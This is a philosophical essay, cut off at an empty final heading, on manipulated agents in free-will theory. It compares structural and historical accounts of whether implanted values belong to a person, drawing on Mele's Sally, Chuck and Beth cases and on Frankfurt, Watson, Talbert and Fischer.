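# Manipulated agents and the ownership of implanted values

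## The thought experiments and the question they raise

In the philosophy of free will, a manipulated agent is a person whose values or decisions someone else has secretly produced, usually by brainwashing or brain surgery that nobody can yet perform. Philosophers invent such people to test theories about when someone acts freely, when she deserves praise or blame, and what makes a value her own. The best-known examples come from Alfred Mele, a philosopher at Florida State University, who has been writing and revising them since the 1990s. Most of the discussion concerns what the victim does before she learns of the manipulation. Philosophers have written less about what she should make of her new values if she finds out.

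### Sally, Chuck and an older pair

*Moral Responsibility: Radical Reversals and Original Designs* (Mele 2016) describes Chuck, who enjoys killing people and deliberately made himself that way. When he was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals, but not wholeheartedly. He sometimes felt guilty or squeamish, and he occasionally thought about stopping. But he wanted to be someone who does as he pleases, and he despised conventional morality as a system designed by weaklings for weaklings. So he set out to get rid of his qualms by doing cruel things more and more often, until he had hardened himself against guilt and left no room for mercy. Chuck then kills a man called Don. Mele thinks that if anyone in Chuck's world is responsible for anything, Chuck is responsible for killing Don.

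Unlike Chuck, Sally worked hard to become kind. As a teenager she had come to see herself, with some justification, as self-centered, petty and somewhat cruel. The adult Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. She gives years to the needy and the local Girl Scouts, and even the thought of killing a fly disturbs her. She could not develop a desire to do anyone serious harm. Then one night, while she sleeps, a team of psychologists who have worked out what drives Chuck replace her values with copies of his, leaving her memory intact.

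She wakes up wanting to stalk and kill her neighbor George. She has always found George unpleasant, but the desire surprises her because she remembers what she was like yesterday. When she thinks it over, the desire fits everything she now values, and she can find no good reason not to kill him, provided she can get away with it. She concludes that she has finally understood morality, which would also explain why she has changed. That afternoon she kills George. When she falls asleep, the psychologists undo their work, and the next morning she is as sweet as ever.

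Mele calls this story One Bad Day. The manipulated woman is named Beth in the 2016 article and Sally in the 2019 book *Manipulated Agents*, from which Taylor Cyr quotes the case at length in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*. Mele judges that Sally is not morally responsible for killing George, and that Chuck earns no credit in a reverse story where the psychologists make him kind for a day. The two killers share their values and their way of deliberating, so, as Robert Hartman points out in *Alfred R. Mele, Manipulated Agents*, only their histories can explain a difference in responsibility. On a structural view, ownership or responsibility depends only on a person's present psychology, while on a historical view it also depends on how she came to have that psychology. Anyone who blames Chuck and excuses Sally has a reason to prefer the historical view.

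Mele calls a case like Sally's a radical reversal, in which a mature person's values suddenly change to opposite ones. In original design, by contrast, someone determines how a person's whole life will go before that person exists.

Mele's older example, from 1995, compares two philosophers and involves no killing. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has examined and refined over many years, and she is confident that long days in the office would ruin a life she likes. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. In Cyr's version in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, the dean hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then "new-wave brainwashers" to instill Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and remove whatever competes with it. Neither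 woman knows about this. Soon afterwards, Beth stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done without the brainwashing.

Manipulation cases predate Mele's work. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (Gabriel De Marco and Taylor Cyr, 2024) lists Richard Taylor in 1963 and Michael Slote in 1980 among the earliest to use them, as counterexamples to particular theories of freedom. In 1985 Robert Kane named the general phenomenon covert non-constraining control. The controller doesn't threaten or restrain anyone, but arranges things so that the other person, without feeling any pressure, wants and therefore chooses only what the controller has planned.

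Kane meant this as a challenge to theories on which people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything, since no such theory could guarantee that a hidden controller would fail. Mele concedes that there is no such guarantee but denies that this matters much, because we can still decline to blame Sally even though the psychologists succeed in controlling her. In a review of *Manipulated Agents*, Christian Wenzel accepts that answer but doubts Kane's label. He suggests that if the new values conflict sharply with a person's earlier character, the manipulation does constrain her, whether or not she notices. This objection assumes that Sally's earlier character still matters after the manipulation.

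### What the words mean

An end is something a person values for its own sake, while a means is something she values because she believes it leads to something else. Suppose the dean had lied to Beth and told her that longer hours would bring promotion. She would then value long hours as a means, and would probably lose interest in them when she discovered the lie. The brainwashers instead make the work itself matter to her, so she has no false belief about promotion to correct. This is why it's hard to say how learning the truth should affect a value like Beth's, and why the cases of interest are those in which the manipulators implant an end.

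Mele uses a deliberately thin definition of valuing, repeated in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025). A person values something, at least thinly, if and only if she has a positive motivational attitude toward it (roughly, she wants it) and believes it to be good. Mele offers this definition only to make the stories clear, not as a theory of value. It covers means as well as ends, so for something to be an end, she must also value it for itself. Her attitude and her belief might respond differently to bad news.

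An implanted value is one that someone else has covertly produced in a person, without her consent and not through her own reasoning. This method is usually called bypassing, because the manipulators go around her capacities to assess the value and to accept or reject it. Ordinary manipulation rarely works this way. Cyr's introductory essay *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes cases like Beth's from deceiving people, playing on their emotions, threatening them or nudging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* draws a similar line between ordinary manipulation and the "global" kind in the free-will literature, and adds that few people have explored how the two relate.

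These stories come from the debate about free will. Determinism is the thesis that at any instant exactly one future is physically possible, a formulation Mele borrows from Peter van Inwagen in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting* (2013). Compatibilism about responsibility is the view that someone could be responsible for something even if determinism were true, and incompatibilism is the denial of that view. Incompatibilists argue that if a victim of manipulation isn't responsible, and doesn't differ in any way that matters from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, then the ordinary person isn't responsible either. The two standard examples are Derk Pereboom's Professor Plum, whom neuroscientists manipulate into committing murder, and Mele's Ernie, whom a goddess designs as a zygote to perform a particular act thirty years later.

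Sally's case can be puzzling whatever one thinks about determinism. Mele, who is officially agnostic about compatibilism, illustrates this with a version in which there is a tiny chance that the brainwashing will fall short and a tiny chance that Sally will break down before she acts. Neither happens, and she kills George. Mele expects that most people who excused her in the original story will excuse her here too, although nothing determined that she would kill him.

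### Blame, ownership and what to do

Sally's story raises at least three questions, which are easy to confuse. Is she to blame for killing George? Is the value she acted on hers? If she learned where that value came from, what should she do about it?

The question about blame concerns moral responsibility. In *Manipulated Agents*, an interview with the Social Trends Institute, Mele explains this as deserving blame or credit for an action from a moral point of view. You deserve no blame if you bump into a stranger on a crowded train through no fault of your own, but you might deserve some credit if you push her out of the way of falling luggage.

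A value is a person's own, in the sense used here, when acting on it counts as governing herself. Many writers treat ownership as a condition of blame, so that Sally isn't blameworthy if the murderous values aren't hers. But some philosophers separate the two. Matthew Talbert, in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009), discusses an earlier Beth, whom manipulators turn into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if this Beth maliciously injured someone, blaming her would be appropriate, because blame is a reaction to ill will and she would be full of it. He recognizes that a critic could grant the ill will but deny that it is properly Beth's. That disagreement is about ownership, and an account of blame alone won't settle it. De Marco and Cyr report a 2017 argument by John Martin Fischer, who suggests that our unease about manipulated people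 is a response to their loss of autonomy, and that a person can lack autonomy and still be responsible.

The separation also occurs in ordinary cases. Talbert describes someone who neglects an obligation because a trivial pastime is more tempting, and who disapproves of the temptation even while giving in. We often blame such people without supposing that the temptation expresses what they stand for. Conversely, someone may act out of a loyalty that is entirely her own and do harm only because a third party lied to her about the facts, in which case the harm may not be her fault.

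The wrong done to the victim also does not show that she is blameless. Cyr's introductory essay retells Beth's story with a student in place of the philosopher. A professor has her brainwashed into caring more about her studies, and she skips a camping trip and offends her friends. Cyr takes it as clear that the professor wronged her, and asks separately whether her friends may blame her for ditching them. By contrast, David Alm, whom De Marco and Cyr mention, holds that a manipulated person has a reason to resent what happened to her and that this is enough to remove her responsibility.

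Answers about blame and ownership still leave open what a manipulated agent should do with the implanted value. Sally's teenage pettiness was her own if anything was, since no one had implanted it, yet she decided that it was bad and got rid of it. So a person can own a value and have excellent reason to drop it. It also seems possible to have good reason to keep a value that is not one's own. Suppose that, after the dean's intervention, Beth's devotion to philosophy is not really hers. It might still be a good thing to be devoted to, and she might do well to keep it and make it hers over time. Whether that is right depends on arguments about origins and reasons that no theory of blame supplies.

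### Sally told

In the standard cases, the victim never learns of the manipulation. Sally kills George believing that she has seen the light. The psychologists remove the implanted values before she wakes the next day. She presumably remembers the murder, since they never altered her memory, but Mele's story ends there. Ann and Beth never hear about the dean's project. The student in Cyr's version doesn't know why she would rather study than go camping.

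There is a good methodological reason for this silence. The stories compare two nearly identical agents, and the comparison is useful only if both have the same relevant psychology when they act. If Sally knew what had happened to her, she would have a belief about her own values that Chuck lacks, and a defender of the structural view could use that belief to explain any difference between them. Her ignorance avoids this problem, but it has also influenced the theory. Mele's detailed condition for excusing people like Sally covers her earlier character, her responsibility for it, her lack of consent and the source of her remaining ability to act otherwise, but not whether she knows what happened.

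In a variant of the story, which this report calls "Sally told", it is the morning after the psychologists' visit. Sally is awake and wants to kill George, but has not yet acted on the desire. Someone shows her recordings of the night, the psychologists' notes and the file on Chuck as proof of what happened, and she believes it. "Disclosure" is the moment when she learns and believes the truth.

The case assumes that the psychologists do not come back at bedtime to restore Sally's old values, since that would end the problem overnight. Sally must also be able to respond to what she learns. In One Bad Day her new values leave no room for mercy, but Mele has a milder version in which she can still see moral reasons against the killing and could act on them, although they have very little influence on her. Sally told is the Sally of that milder version. The case also assumes that she is the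 same person who went to bed. Some philosophers worry that so drastic a change replaces one person with another, but Mele thinks that the victim survives it.

She already knew that she was kind yesterday and isn't today, so the disclosure changes only how she explains the difference. She had attributed it to insight, and now she knows that a team of psychologists copied the values from a killer's head. In Kane's terms, the control is no longer covert, but she still has the values it produced. Since George is alive, there is no killing to blame her for yet, and she still has to decide what to do with those values.

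She might reject the desire and still feel it, as an unwilling addict feels a craving. If her refusal to identify with it is settled, philosophers call this alienation. Her old values are gone, so the refusal would need another source. Perhaps it comes from the faint hold that moral reasons still have on her. It could even come from the values she now shares with Chuck, since someone who prizes doing as she pleases may dislike learning that she has been doing what a team of psychologists wanted.

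Or Sally might read the file, be unconcerned, and keep the value. Gunnar Björnsson, in *Quality of will and radical value reversals* (2020), describes Billy, a good father of three small children whom manipulators make selfish overnight. Billy is surprised to find himself thinking of leaving the children alone and sneaking off to play golf, but he also finds it liberating and exhilarating. He doesn't know the cause, but he might feel no less liberated if he did, and Sally might likewise decide that the psychologists had done her a favor.

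She might be torn. Mele's two-part definition of valuing suggests that she could still want George dead but no longer believe that it would be good, or still believe that it would be good but no longer want it. In either case she has stopped valuing the killing, in Mele's sense, without having reached a settled view of it.

Or she might keep the value and resent what the psychologists did. Patricia Greenspan remarks, about the more serious kinds of manipulation, that it would be reasonable to resent having someone set up your choices behind your back. A person can resent the manipulator and still be truly attached to the implanted value. Beth the philosopher, for example, might learn that the dean paid for the manipulation, file a complaint and demand his resignation, then go back to work on her manuscript the same day because it interests her.

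Beth is also the better case because nobody thinks it wrong to spend an evening reviewing a manuscript. Sally should not kill George, wherever her wish to do so came from, so it is hard to tell how much of our answer depends on what the psychologists did and how much on the wrongness of killing him. If Beth has a reason to give up her new love of work, beyond simply missing her old life, it has to come from how she got it.

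## The view that present endorsement makes a value one's own

On the structural view, Beth's love of her work is her own if she endorses it now, however she came to have it, and the dean's scheme gives her a grievance against the dean but no reason to think of the value as foreign. Philosophers who hold this view accept that result even in cases of brainwashing. They think everyone's values ultimately come from something other than the person's own choice, so an unchosen origin can't make a value foreign.

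### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt gave the view its best-known form in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Gary Watson reprinted beside his own alternative in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt begins with the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be without, a first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a therapist who treats addicts and wants to know what the craving is like. The therapist wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he can't get any. Frankfurt is more interested in a stronger attitude, which he calls a second-order volition. To have one is to want a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

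Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries to resist it, but always fails. Both the craving and the wish to abstain are his desires in a literal sense, but he sides with the wish to abstain, so he can meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. The "wanton" addict has no view about which desire should win. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt denies that this addict's will is free, because he could not stop even if he wanted to, but holds that he takes the drug freely, because he has made the desire his own by wanting it to move him.

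How he became an addict plays no part in this. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that someone else addicted him on purpose, and says that both may then be fully responsible for his taking the drug, so the manipulator's responsibility would not reduce the addict's. Frankfurt compares them to two people who, unknown to each other, flick separate switches for the same light simultaneously. Each is fully but not solely responsible for the light going on.

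In one of Frankfurt's examples of a second-order volition, a man wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. After the brainwashing, Beth is hard to distinguish from him. Mele describes her reflecting on her new preferences, finding that they support a life of philosophy, and embracing that life wholeheartedly. If the man's desire is his own, then on Frankfurt's account Beth's desire is also her own.

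### The devil/neurologist

In "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), Frankfurt discusses a "devil/neurologist" who can produce any mental state in a subject. If the devil/neurologist interferes constantly and produces each thought and movement separately, the subject is a puppet with no character of his own to connect one state to the next, and Frankfurt denies that such a subject acts freely or even counts as a person. But the devil/neurologist might instead give the subject a stable character and then leave him alone. What the subject does from then on depends on that character and on what happens to him, as it does for anyone, and Frankfurt sees no reason why he could not be free and responsible.

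Frankfurt still held this view in 2002. In a reply quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, he accepts that a manipulator may give someone a whole new character, and holds that the person is then responsible for the choices that character leads to. He argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether they are natural forces or another person's designs.

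The distinction between a puppet and a stable character needn't concede anything to the historical view, because the puppet's problem is that nothing in him explains what he does at the time he does it. Talbert similarly holds that Beth's implanted values explain her conduct "from the inside", by informing her judgments about what to do, whereas a manipulator who directly causes each of her acts is expressing his own values through her. In Sally told, the psychologists stopped after one night, so Sally counts as free by Frankfurt's distinction. The original One Bad Day is harder to classify, because Sally's new character lasts only until bedtime, and it isn't clear how long a character has to last to count as stable.

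### Judging something worth wanting

Watson agrees that ownership depends on the structure of a person's mind, but he thinks Frankfurt picked the wrong structure. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. Watson therefore distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath without valuing the child's drowning at all. A person may also have a lasting desire without valuing its object. A man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil sees no value in acting on them, whereas someone who chooses celibacy as the better life can admit that he is giving something up.

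For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. These values make up her valuational system, which combines with her factual beliefs to yield her judgments about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever actually moves her to act. She acts freely to the extent that her judgments move her, and unfreely when something else prevents them from doing so.

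One of Watson's examples is close to brainwashing. A man brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it even though he now sees no justification for staying married. His upbringing produced the aversion, much as the brainwashers produced Beth's appetite for long hours. But Watson holds that the aversion isn't one of the man's values because his present judgment doesn't support it. If his judgment did support it, the aversion would be one of his values, even with the same upbringing.

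If the psychologists had given Sally only a craving to kill, Watson could say that the craving was not among her values. But they replaced her values, and the killing accords with the new ones. Watson adds that a person cannot step back from all her evaluations at once, because she can reject some ends only from the standpoint of others. Sally no longer has her old values, so she has little basis for seeing the new ones as foreign.

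In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson objects that Frankfurt's account cannot handle questions about where second-order attitudes come from, since the citizens of *Brave New World* might have exactly the wills they want. He admits in a footnote that the objection applies equally to his own account. Mele proposes a historical condition to try to fill this gap in both accounts.

### What gives endorsement its authority

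Structural theorists have had to work hardest to answer the objection that a second-order volition is itself just another desire. This objection does not depend on brainwashing. Watson asks why someone who can be indifferent to which of her first-order desires wins can't be equally indifferent to her second-order ones. Adding a third order only raises the same question about third-order desires. John Martin Fischer, in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), likens this to being told that the earth rests on a giant tortoise, which rests on another giant tortoise.

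Frankfurt anticipated the problem in 1971, writing that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson replied that this amounts to an arbitrary refusal to consider still higher orders. Frankfurt came to agree that something was wrong. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that he later called his talk of decisive commitment "terribly obscure" and tried again.

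Frankfurt later compared identifying with a desire to checking a sum. Someone who stops rechecking a column of figures has decided that no more checking is warranted, according to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, though a reason to revise the answer might still turn up. In Frankfurt's 1987 version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone identifies with a desire if she has an unopposed higher-order volition to act on it and judges that further deliberation would not change her mind. An addict who has given up the struggle and drearily accepts his craving would still meet these conditions. By 1994 Frankfurt also required the person to take an active part, so that she is fully integrated with her own will, which he calls wholeheartedness.

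The example of checking a sum answers the charge of arbitrariness well, since it is sensible to stop checking even though one could always go on. It also suggests how disclosure might matter, because if you have stopped checking and then learn that somebody tampered with your calculator, you have a reason to check again, even though the total may still be right. Sally is in roughly this position when she reads the psychologists' file, but her checking is harder because they also supplied most of the standards she would use.

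Watson's account faces the same problem. David Velleman asked in 1992 why a person's evaluative judgments, rather than her other mental states, should represent her standpoint. Watson can reply that she needs some evaluations to be an agent at all, but this doesn't explain why any particular set has authority. Michael Bratman's answer is more substantial. He argues that self-governing policies, such as a commitment to work hard after dinner, have this authority because they connect a person's activities over time and so help to make her the same person from year to year.

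This is probably the best explanation of the three, but it weakens the structural view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Bratman's theory as historical, because manipulators who cut the connections between a person's present and past would damage what gives her policies their authority. Beth's devotion to long hours would have no such connections on her first evening with the manuscript, but it would have many after ten years.

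### Malice with an outside source

Talbert agrees with Frankfurt about manipulated agents but thinks that appealing to higher and higher orders of desire causes problems. He prefers to ask whether the person acted on a desire because she took something to be a reason for acting that way. He takes an example of acting without a reason from Warren Quinn, who imagines being disposed to turn on any radio that is off, though he has no interest in hearing anything. Talbert calls this an urge. Someone driven by an irresistible urge doesn't reveal what she cares about, so he is willing to excuse her. He also excuses the soldiers in *The Manchurian Candidate*, whose brainwashers produce their words and movements without changing their values. He would excuse all of them just as readily if there had been no manipulator, because their own judgments about reasons did not produce their actions.

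Beth's judgments do produce her actions. Talbert imagines that her implanted zeal leads her to injure Ann deliberately to delay Ann's research. If we tell Ann that she may not blame Beth, we are asking her to treat the injury like an accident or an animal attack, even though Beth set Ann's interests aside after calm reflection. Beth's malice is still malice even though it was implanted. Talbert also asks us to imagine Beth ten years later. It is hard to believe that she could go a decade without deserving praise or blame for anything. Yet if she wasn't responsible on the first day, it is also hard to see what could make her responsible later, because her implanted values would influence any reassessment she made of them.

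This is persuasive about Ann's resentment but less so about ownership. Talbert says that, in a sense, the values a person acts on must be that person's own, and in that sense Beth's are obviously hers. But self-government seems to require more than having values that guide one's actions. Fischer makes a related point in the O'Connor and Sandis volume. Identification, as Frankfurt understands it, needs no basis, rational or otherwise, and Fischer thinks this suits an account of moral responsibility better than an account of autonomy, which involves listening to one's own voice.

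Björnsson also starts from the quality of a person's will, but he gives the manipulation more weight. On his account, someone is to blame for something if and only if it is morally bad and happened, in a normal way, because her will fell short of what morality demands of her. A value reversal can therefore reduce blame in two ways. First, what we can reasonably demand of people depends on what they are capable of, and Billy, the father whom manipulators made selfish overnight, may be less capable of putting his children before his golf. If so, he falls short by less. Second, when an ordinary selfish father leaves his children alone, this usually results from a long series of earlier failures, which add to his blame. Billy has no such history, because the manipulation cut the normal connection between how he used to care and how he acts now.

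Neither consideration clears Billy completely, since he could still have stayed at home. Björnsson admits that he is torn and sometimes feels Billy isn't to blame at all. He explains this by the way we pick out causes. When lightning burns down a house, most people name the lightning as the cause, but a fire engineer may name the missing lightning rod. An overnight change of character is so remarkable that it draws our attention in the same way, and Billy's selfishness then looks like a mere link between the manipulation and his trip to the golf course. Björnsson argues that we should judge blame from the everyday perspective, in which a person's will counts as the explanation of what he does. A critic might reply that this perspective doesn't suit a case as unusual as Billy's.

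### Nobody chooses the starting point

Defenders of the historical view face a regress of their own. Mele blames Chuck partly because he made himself into a killer. Talbert replies that only someone who already found a killer's life attractive would set out to do that. If Chuck has to be responsible for becoming a killer, he would seem to have to be responsible for finding that life attractive too, and Talbert sees no principled place to stop the regress. In the end Chuck simply found himself with certain inclinations and was satisfied with them, as Sally did when she woke up.

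Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, develops a similar argument from Greg Egan's science fiction story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". At twelve, the narrator, Mark, has a brain tumor that keeps him almost constantly happy. Treatment saves his life but damages his brain, and for nearly two decades he can feel no pleasure. Then a doctor gives him a neural prosthesis based on records from 4,000 dead men. At first he enjoys everything, because everything pleased at least one of the donors. All music sounds wonderful to him and all faces look beautiful. The doctor then adds software that lets him set his own tastes with imaginary sliders. He makes himself crave fruit instead of junk food. He also wants to love one person more than the rest, so he turns off his interest in everybody for a week and turns it back on when a woman named Julia walks into the bookstore where he works.

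Mark worries that it wasn't really he who chose her, but by the end of the story he no longer does. Looking at his father, he reflects that his parents and ten million ancestors are already in his head, and wonders what difference 4,000 more could make. He concludes that everyone has to "carve a life out of the same legacy."

Cyr argues that a person can act freely from a character she had no control over. If people ever act freely, each of them must at some point do so for the first time. They can't have controlled the character behind that first free act, because controlling it would have taken an earlier free act. So Sally's lack of control over her character doesn't by itself make her unfree. Cyr allows that she is less free than most adults, since control comes in degrees, as it does with a novice's tennis serve and an expert's, and people can gain more of it by reshaping what they started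 with. He infers that being programmed wouldn't make an artificial person who met Frankfurt's conditions any less free.

The argument does show that freedom can't require a self-chosen character, but Mele doesn't claim that it does. As Björnsson notes, Mele allows that agents created with their characters already formed might be responsible for what they do, and in Sally's case he objects to what the psychologists did to the person she already was. Mark's case differs from hers in this respect too, because he agreed to the procedure, it restored a capacity he had lost, and afterwards he had far more control over his tastes than most people ever get. His case is better evidence that values from an outside source can become one's own than that Sally's were hers when she woke up.

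Mark also knows where his tastes come from, and few other characters in this debate are told anything comparable. Cyr considers the objection that Mark is free only because he knows this, and replies that ordinary people would then fail the test, because they can't trace their values to their exact origins. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how such knowledge affects the people who get it. In the story, Mark still endorses his tastes despite knowing their origin. When he tells Julia everything, she at first says that they chose each other and he has nothing to be sorry for, but she leaves him the next day, unwilling to carry on a relationship with 4,000 dead men. Mark could turn off his grief with a slider, but he decides not to.

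### The verdict on Sally told

For a structural theorist, the new belief Sally gets from the file matters only through its effect on what she endorses. If she reads the file and still wants to be moved by her desire to kill George, she is like the willing addict, and the desire is hers even though she now knows the psychologists gave it to her. If she turns against the desire, she is like the unwilling addict, and the desire is no longer hers.

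Watson's account gives the same result, because an end that someone sincerely disclaims is no longer one of her values. On either account, the value is hers until she rejects it, so if she had killed George at breakfast, before anyone showed her the file, she would have acted on her own value. If she is torn, it may not yet be settled whether the value is hers. Frankfurt says that someone with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires is in danger of having no second-order volition at all, in which case the desire to kill would be neither one she has made her own nor one she has rejected.

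The two accounts can imply different answers in Beth's case. After learning about the dean, she might conclude that long hours are not worth what she gives up for them, but still like being someone who gets absorbed in work. Frankfurt could count the devotion as hers, while Watson would say that she no longer values it. Or she might think philosophy as worthwhile as ever but want to be rid of a drive that the dean paid for. Watson expects such cases to be unusual, since whatever makes an action seem worth doing is normally also a reason to want the desire for it to prevail. But learning about the dean gives Beth a reason to object to the desire without obviously giving her a reason to think less of philosophy.

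None of this helps Beth or Sally decide whether to go on endorsing the value. A structural theorist can tell each of them just that the value will be hers if and only if she does.

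## The view that a value's history decides whether it is one's own

Historical theorists think that Sally's approval of her new values isn't enough to make them hers, because a team of psychologists installed them overnight. Their main evidence is Mele's contrast between Sally and Chuck, who are psychologically alike when they kill but have very different pasts.

Mele's claim is about direct responsibility. A person is directly responsible for an action when her responsibility for it doesn't derive wholly from her responsibility for something else. A drunk driver who runs over a pedestrian may be responsible only because he chose to drink earlier, and a structural theorist can agree that the past matters in that case. Mele holds that the past can matter even when responsibility doesn't derive from an earlier choice, so two people could do the same thing from the same internal condition (the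 same psychology, leaving aside how they came to have it) and only one of them might be responsible.

### Mele's four conditions

Mele's principle, which he labels NFMR, describes one kind of history that rules out responsibility. An agent does not act freely, and is not responsible for what she does, if all four of these things are true:

1. For years before the manipulation, her values ruled out her even acquiring a desire to do that kind of thing. Sally could not have come to want to kill anyone.
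2. She was morally responsible for having those long-standing values. Sally had worked hard to become kind.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values and made the act attractive to her. The psychologists did this to Sally while she slept.
4. Because of the change, either she has at least a "Luther-style" inability to do anything else, or she can do something else only thanks to values that the manipulation produced and that are radically unlike her old ones.

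The reference to Luther comes from Daniel Dennett's discussion of Martin Luther's remark that he could do no other. Luther's self-control was intact, but the situation seemed so clear to him that he could not back down. Sally in One Bad Day is in the same position, because her new values rule out mercy. In the milder version, a weak moral concern would let her spare George, and NFMR covers her only if the psychologists also produced that concern.

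NFMR is deliberately limited to conditions under which people are not responsible, and leaves open whether anyone outside those conditions is. Cyr takes it to cover Beth too, but Beth fits it less neatly than Sally does. The old Beth ranked many things above philosophy, but she could still have sometimes wanted to spend an evening on a manuscript. So the principle works best when the implanted value is shocking, and helps less with a harmless value like Beth's, where the wickedness of the act can't distort our judgment.

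### Bypassing, and values a person cannot shed

NFMR is about actions, while Mele's older account is about what makes a value one's own. De Marco's *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (2022) explains how the two differ. In 1995 Mele held that a person has a value authentically only if she isn't compelled to have it. Roughly, she is compelled if something bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and left her practically unable to shed the value, and she hadn't arranged for this to happen.

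Mele calls a value unsheddable over some period if the person can neither get rid of it nor significantly weaken it in that time. An unsheddable value can still be one's own. A devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children, and few people would call his love foreign to him for that reason. The problem arises when someone can't shed a value that she acquired without using her own judgment. NFMR doesn't use the term, which had caused some confusion.

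De Marco points out that being compelled to have a value is not the same as being compelled to act on it. It seems to follow that Beth's devotion to philosophy might not be authentically hers even though she is responsible for staying late, provided that she could have acted on some older value and gone home.

Bypassing alone can't excuse people, because it happens to everyone. Mele's example is Carl, who has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives Carl a medium-strength urge to eat one, and Carl gives in about 5% of the time. He also has similar urges that the manipulator doesn't cause. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack should depend on whether the manipulator caused the urge.

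This raises the question of how much bypassing is too much. Cyr imagines a series of cases from Carl to someone brainwashed as thoroughly as Beth, and objects that nothing Mele has said rules out a sharp cutoff at which responsibility vanishes. De Marco suggests that a bypassing account could instead let responsibility decrease as the change grows more severe and leaves the person less able to do otherwise. That seems the sensible reply, although it means giving up a simple yes or no about whether many of the people in between are responsible.

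### A clean record or the right experience

Historical requirements on responsibility can be negative or positive. A negative requirement is that the agent must not have a history of the wrong sort, so an agent with no past at all would meet it. A positive requirement is that she must have a history of the right sort. Similarly, a job applicant straight out of school can easily have a clean criminal record but can't have five years' experience. NFMR yields only a negative requirement, and Mele has been reluctant to go further because of strange imagined cases of agents with no past.

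Athena is an imagined agent who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and a robust ability to shed any of them. Mele argued in 1995 that nothing need then prevent the values from being autonomously hers. If she can shed them instantly, they may be hers from the start, and she could apparently be responsible for the first thing she does. Any positive requirement on a value's history implies that this is impossible. Mele doesn't insist that Athena is possible, and Donald Davidson would have denied that a being who appeared in this way had any thoughts yet. But Mele thinks that if she is possible, she is a counterexample to any such requirement.

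Mele's "minutelings" avoid Davidson's worry. Scientists keep cloned human bodies unconscious for years while they grow. They give each body a complete copy of a real person's psychology, including false memories, and the resulting being lives for at most a minute. Mele places a minuteling and the normal person it copies in exactly similar situations, where each must immediately make a morally significant decision. He is agnostic about whether the minuteling is responsible for its decision. He admits that someone might count it as the same person as the original, in which case its first action happened long ago.

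It is hard to have firm opinions about minutelings, who live for only sixty seconds. Mele treats them only as a reason for caution and doesn't rest his case against structural views on them. One could turn NFMR into a positive requirement by adding that a responsible agent must have acted at least once before, but Mele thinks this would teach us very little about responsibility.

### Taking responsibility

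John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a much more demanding positive requirement in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that an action must come from a "mechanism" that is the agent's own. A mechanism is a process that leads to action, such as ordinary practical reasoning. An agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world, and as a fair target of the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and respect, through which people hold one another responsible. These beliefs must also rest, in an appropriate way, on her evidence. A child might acquire such evidence by hitting a playmate, seeing him cry, and finding that he is angry with her.

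Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, apply this view to Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon secretly gives her the opposite commitment, along with higher-order desires that support it. Her new outlook responds to reasons, in that she would change her mind if she saw a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza still think she isn't responsible for acting on it, because she hasn't yet taken responsibility for the mechanism behind it. They say her choices are not hers, in a sense they admit is hard to specify.

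Michael Bratman asked Fischer and Ravizza how they tell one mechanism from another. This is a serious difficulty because Mary still deliberates as she always has, and if her practical reasoning is the same mechanism as before, she took responsibility for it long ago. Fischer and Ravizza concede that they have no worked-out theory of how to distinguish mechanisms. They rely on what seems natural, which is that reasoning with surgically implanted inputs is different in kind from ordinary reasoning. I think most people would agree. But then we are using the judgment that Mary's new outlook is foreign to help identify the mechanism, when the theory was supposed to explain that judgment.

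In his 2025 article, Mele objects to the evidence condition. He describes Phil, a kind man who has believed for years, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target of the reactive attitudes. One night, brain surgeons secretly give him the opposite belief without drawing on any of his past experience. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does on weekends, and for once he thinks he deserves some credit. His new belief about himself doesn't rest on evidence in the way Fischer and Ravizza require, so on their account he deserves none. Mele expects few readers to agree, and even those who think Phil needs the belief to deserve credit may not think it matters where he got it.

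The example counts against the evidence condition, but we learn less from it about implanted values, because the surgeons did not change Phil's kindness. He would probably have gone to the building site anyway, and that may be why we are willing to give him credit.

### Growing up

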